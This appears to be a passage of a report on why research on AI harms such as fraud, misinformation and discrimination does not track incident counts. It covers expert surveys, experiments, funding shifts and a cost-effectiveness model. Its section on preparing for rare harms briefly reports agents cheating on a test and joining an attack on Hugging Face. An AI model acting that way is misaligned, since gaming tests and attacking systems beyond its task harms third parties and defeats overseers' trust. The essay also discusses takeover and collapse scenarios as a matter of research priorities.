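Surveys of thousands of people could hide the views of a small group with more influence than its size suggests, such as people who run safety organisations or advise donors. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who were due to attend a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. The median among conference authors who considered the next 100 years was 5%.

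Commenters on the survey pointed out that the organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook, and that people who worry mostly about present harms would be unlikely to attend. One also objected that attendees had been sent memos arguing for some of the priorities the survey found. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. The survey is therefore poor evidence about AI researchers in general but reasonable evidence about this group.

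Even people alarmed enough to want a pause in AI development often worry about misinformation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with people who signed it, several of whom placed the spread of misinformation among the most urgent risks. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machine learning, feared that propagandists would use AI to "manipulate the political landscape".

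A strong belief in catastrophic risk probably explains why some organisations work on little else. It is a weak explanation for the neglect of misinformation, because many of the same people see misinformation as part of the danger.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Attention on existential risk from AI* describes a related dispute. Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms such as biased algorithms, and others reply that both concerns can coexist.

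Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style constant.

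Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, which rose slightly in the first experiment. All groups in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

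One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look positive by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found no such drop. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would describe these results better than the paper's unqualified title.

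The experiment also tests public attention rather than researchers' choices. A person can spend a few minutes reading five headlines and come away more worried about everything, but a researcher has only one career. A million dollars donated to work on runaway AI can't also fund an audit of hiring software, so money can move from one risk to the other even as concern about both grows.

Testing whether safety research has displaced research on bias would require tracking people and grants. It would be evidence of displacement if safety programmes had mostly recruited researchers who used to study bias, and evidence against it if they had recruited people who would otherwise have gone into finance or ordinary software work. Fairness research kept growing while safety research grew rapidly, so any displacement hasn't been strong enough to shrink the fairness field.

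### Donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and has organised its AI grants around catastrophic risks for about a decade. In November 2023, ten other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced over $200 million for AI in the public interest, with democracy and rights among the priorities. That figure is a pledge rather than a record of spending, and neither example includes a breakdown by topic, so they don't show how much money reaches research on malicious use, misinformation or discrimination.

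The February 2026 survey shows where people close to the first kind of funding want it to go. They rated several areas from −2 (spend much less) to +2 (spend much more). AI that helps a small group of humans seize power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spent on it. AI systems that take over by themselves scored −0.14. The question was about what the existential-risk community should do, so ordinary fraud and bias were barely under consideration.

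If donors follow these preferences, research on malicious use could grow, since that category includes would-be dictators who use AI. But the new work would focus on surveillance and seizures of power, and would do little for people who lose their savings to voice-cloning scams.

Attendees also broadly agreed in their memos that AI safety now lacks talented people more than it lacks money. If so, a new grant programme for research on fraud or bias would compete with safety organisations mainly for staff.

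### Government decisions in 2025

On 18 April 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, announced in *Updates on priorities* (2025) that it had ended awards that didn't fit its priorities. These included awards on "diversity, equity, and inclusion (DEI) and misinformation/disinformation", according to the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, whom the science magazine Eos quoted.

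The agency cited freedom of speech, saying it would no longer prioritise research on misinformation that could infringe Americans' constitutional rights, Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in *The New York Times*. According to text the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted from its website, the agency rules out research meant to combat misinformation in a way that "advances a preferred narrative" on matters of public debate. Panchanathan presented the changes as a response to priorities set by Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said this "could not be further from the truth" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on NSF Terminating Awards*, 2025).

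The NSF's first round of cancellations covered about 430 grants worth $328 million, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to ThreatBeat's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. Nearly two dozen were on disinformation, election security, protecting physical systems from cyberattack, or a scholarship programme for cybersecurity students. Misinformation research was therefore a small part of the cuts, but the field was never large, and losing even ten grants could matter.

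The policy probably affects research on propaganda more than research on chatbots' mistakes. A project to stop a model from inventing court cases doesn't target anyone's opinions and can be described as work on reliability. Research on discrimination is more exposed, because Panchanathan wrote that projects whose impact is limited to groups defined by a protected characteristic don't serve the agency's priorities. An official could read that as covering a study of whether lending software disadvantages Black applicants.

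Two months earlier, on 14 February 2025, the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. Mai's later study of fraud for the institute fits that remit. The decision could therefore widen the gap for discrimination and narrow it for fraud.

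In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. Many companies use this guide, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to decide what to test. Removing the references would affect companies' testing before it affected academic papers.

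### What came too late to cause the gap

These government decisions cannot have caused the gap that Rao and colleagues measured, because the data for that study end in January 2025. Strauss and colleagues' count of papers stops in March 2025, a month before the NSF's announcement and only weeks after the British one. Silva and Oduro's count runs to the end of 2025, so the cuts could have affected some of its last papers. But research takes months to publish, and those papers are a small part of a total that goes back to 2020.

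Donors' interest in catastrophe, industry's influence over research and researchers' own beliefs have all existed long enough to have contributed to the gap in coverage. Industry's influence best fits the evidence on misinformation, because it could explain why researchers who are strongly concerned about misinformation publish on other subjects. However, the evidence for that influence is mostly researchers' opinion that industry has too much say, which isn't proof.

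The 2025 decisions could still widen the gap from 2026 onwards. If the NSF's cuts matter, the number of misinformation papers from American universities should fall relative to the number from countries that kept their funding. A fall everywhere would suggest another cause, such as researchers losing interest after the 2024 elections involved less AI-made deception than many had expected.

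## Whether research should follow the frequency of harm

How much research a harm deserves depends on its frequency, its severity, how much work people already do on it, and how much difference more work would make. A gap between research and incidents is therefore not necessarily a mistake. People catch colds far more often than they get cancer, but few would want colds to receive more research than cancer.

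### What an extra dollar would buy

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, combines these considerations in one estimate. Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder, created the first version. It has three factors:

- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. For a recurring harm, that depends on how often it happens and how bad it is.
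- Solvability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling the work on it.
- Neglectedness is how little work people already do.

Doubling the work costs as much as people already spend, so the estimate comes down to:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability ÷ current spending

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voice-cloning scams cost 100,000 people $5,000 each every year, or $500 million in total. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cost $200 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so its expected cost is $2 billion a year. Each problem gets $20 million of research funding a year. Doubling the funding for both would prevent 10% of the scam losses and 5% of the expected losses from the attack.

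| | Scams | Grid attack, 1% a year | Grid attack, 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $500 million | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Loss prevented by doubling research | $50 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of doubling research | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss prevented per extra dollar | $2.50 | $5.00 | $0.50 |

If the annual chance of the grid attack is 1%, an extra dollar does twice as much good against it as against scams, even though an incident database would probably contain many scams and no such attack. If the chance is 0.1%, the dollar does five times as much good against scams. The ranking changes at 0.5%, and experience would be little help in telling whether the true chance is above or below that, because ten years without an attack would be about 90% likely at an annual chance of 1% and 99% likely at 0.1%.

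Existing research can also reverse the ranking. If research on the grid attack had already received $100 million, an extra dollar would prevent only $1 of losses, even at the higher probability.

80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the work solves about as much as the last. If so, a budget is best divided in proportion to the loss that a doubling would prevent on each problem. In the example, a $40 million budget would put about $13 million into scams and $27 million into the grid attack at 1%, or $33 million and $7 million at 0.1%.

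A coverage ratio of 1 would be right for every category only if the average incident did about as much damage in each one and research were about equally good at preventing it, or if differences in severity and solvability happened to cancel out. There is no reason to expect either for fraud, false answers and biased hiring. A ratio below 1 is therefore a reason to look more closely at a category, but it can't show that the category needs more research.

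### Neglected for good or bad reasons

Dividing by current spending favours neglected problems. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglect too much weight with very little justification. 80,000 Hours does warn that neglect is a good sign only if others ignore a problem for bad reasons, and suggests asking whether markets or governments would solve it anyway.

Banks that have to refund victims have a reason to prevent fraud, and police forces investigate it, so fraud may be less neglected than it appears from the small academic literature. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce false answers, since customers want reliable chatbots.

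The market is less likely to correct discrimination, because an employer who buys a biased hiring tool never learns how good the rejected applicants would have been. The shortage of audits of real systems is therefore more likely to be unjustified neglect.

### Preparing for harms that have not happened

Research can take years, so researchers who wait for incidents before starting will often be too late. AI systems that pursue their own goals accounted for 0.3% of recorded incidents up to January 2025. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on a test. Anyone who had set research budgets by the earlier incident counts would have spent almost nothing on that kind of risk.

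This is good evidence against allocating research in proportion to past incidents. It is weaker evidence that researchers had given the risk the right amount of attention, since one event can't show how much was enough.

Rao and colleagues use the forward-looking defence unevenly. They accept it for socioeconomic harms and for overreliance on AI, which they think may be an early sign of wider problems, such as new kinds of mistakes at work. But they call it a blind spot when researchers list less malicious use than the incident data contain. By that standard, researchers can be wrong only by listing too little. Rao and colleagues also say the incident data show that misinformation and bias are urgent because of both frequency and severity, but their comparison counts incidents without measuring severity. Defending attention to a rare harm requires other evidence, such as tests of what AI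 systems can do or a plausible account of how the harm would come about.

Common harms can pass that test as well. One anonymous expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues was most concerned about biased decisions in courts and medicine, AI-written scams, and misinformation, because they can get worse without "speculative breakthroughs". This is convincing for fraud, since cloning a voice is already cheap and criminals can repeat a scam that works. It is harder to predict whether the other two harms will get worse. Chatbots may make fewer errors while people check their answers less, and hiring software may become fairer while it makes more of the decisions.

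Preparing for future disasters also explains only a little of where research effort goes, since hardly any of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted deal directly with catastrophe.

### Estimates of rare and common harms

Experts know least about the kind of probability that decides the invented example. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. Even with cost-effective safeguards, the panel gave all 24 at least a 5% chance. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they set a much higher bar for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

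Saeri's team describes the panel's judgements as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. In the example, a difference of that size was enough to reverse the ranking. The team also warns that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. This is a reason to distrust any research budget that depends on one of these probabilities, though not to treat them as zero.

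Fraud is much easier to measure than a disaster that has never happened. Victims can say what they lost, and an agency can add up the complaints, even if it misses many. Researchers can also test a bank's new warning and find out within months whether fewer customers lose money, which they can't do for a disaster with no past cases.

Discrimination is common, but its harm is hard to quantify. One expert on the panel wrote that unintentional bias in AI decisions was sure to cost over $2 billion a year, then doubted that safeguards could keep the cost under $20 billion. The published comment gives no source for either number. Another expert asked what to compare the harm with, and gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates how well some groups' kidneys work, so patients in those groups are less likely to get a transplant. The alternative to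 the formula might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover.

The same question arises for a hiring tool. A biased tool causes harm even if it is less biased than the managers it replaces, but in that case removing it would cause more harm.

### Whose harm counts as severe

Judgements of severity depend on the scale people use. The panel's scale gave examples of several kinds of harm at each level. The table shows the top four levels for three of these kinds of harm.

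| Level | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, apartheid-like conditions | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
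| Catastrophic | Over $100 billion | Systemic oppression across the world | Global collapse of democracy |

On this scale, "systemic discrimination" and misinformation campaigns are minor harms, at the same level as a loss of no more than $1 million. The $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 would count as severe. An expert who followed the examples closely would therefore rate fraud two levels above both before considering how many people each harm affected.

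Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent. The scale probably lowered the ratings for discrimination, but it can't fully explain why discrimination ranked outside the panel's top five. Discrimination also missed the top five when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, without using the scale.

Silva and Oduro accuse the field more broadly of separating catastrophe from bias according to "whose harm is at stake". They argue that racism against Black people has been catastrophic by any reasonable measure, since people used it to justify slavery and colonialism. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

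A defender of Hinton could reply that extinction would kill everybody, including the people who now suffer discrimination. That is a good argument about severity, but it doesn't address probability, and the example shows how much the conclusion depends on probability. Silva and Oduro's counts of papers can't establish why researchers include some harms and leave out others. The severity scale is better evidence for a more modest version of their claim, that people can unintentionally design a method that gives discrimination a low value.

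*AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks recorded harms by severity instead of giving each one a number, to avoid false precision. It finds that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need the most urgent attention. Weighting incidents this way would probably raise the priority of political disinformation and lower that of ordinary scams. But a ranking doesn't show how many stolen pensions are as bad as one manipulated election, and anyone dividing a budget needs at least a rough answer to that question.

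### Small harms that add up

Many small losses can add up to a large total, as the scams do in the example. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests that smaller harms of different kinds could also make each other worse, gradually weakening society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Most writing on existential risk instead imagines a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

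Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

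The story shows how harms that researchers study separately could combine, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is. One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, it gives little reason to think the world couldn't recover from one.

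Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring for signs that a society is close to a dangerous threshold. Monitoring would be useful even if no such threshold exists, because it would show whether the harms reinforce each other. The proposal doesn't yet justify Kasirzadeh's call for "equal attention" to accumulating risks and superintelligence. The collapse in the story also begins with an enormous cyberattack, which most safety researchers would already call catastrophic.

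Of these harms, disinformation fits this argument best, because distrust would make almost any other emergency harder to manage. Chatbots' accidental errors could have a similar effect if people stopped believing accurate information too. Fraud plays only a small part in the argument, as identity theft, and the case for studying it rests mainly on the total losses. Discrimination appears as unfair profiling that deepens existing inequality. But the case for studying discrimination shouldn't depend on its being a threat to everyone else, because deeply unjust societies have often lasted for generations, and the people they mistreated were harmed whether or not the society collapsed.

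### Whether more research would help

Even a common, severe harm that researchers neglect may need something other than research. The panel in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert compared misinformation with social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. These judgements concern who should act and don't establish which actions would work.

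Policing, including arrests of gangs in other countries, and changes to payment systems may often do more to reduce fraud than another paper on voice cloning. If a bank already knows that delaying large transfers prevents scams but doesn't want to annoy its customers, a law that makes it refund victims would probably achieve more than another study. Research is more useful where nobody knows what works. For example, researchers could test whether a family password protects older people from scams that use cloned voices, or whether they forget to ask for it under pressure.

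Disinformation is a weaker candidate for a large increase in technical research. Better detection of AI-written text does little against a campaign that has no audience. Researchers could more usefully study whether persuasive chatbots can reach voters who didn't volunteer for an experiment. If the chatbots can't, platforms could do most of what is necessary by removing fake accounts.

Reducing accidental misinformation depends more directly on technical research, because a better way to stop a model from inventing facts could improve millions of answers. Companies could also make simpler changes to their products, such as having a chatbot link to a source or decline to state a drug dose when it isn't sure. Researchers could then check whether patients make fewer mistakes, which is a better test than the chatbot's score on a set of questions.

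Research can do most to address discrimination when it uncovers harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues identified a specific fault for the developers to correct, which police or customer complaints probably would not have done. But the study depended on the hospital's records, and most lenders and employers have no reason to share theirs. A law giving independent auditors access to those records might produce more useful research on discrimination than a larger grant programme.
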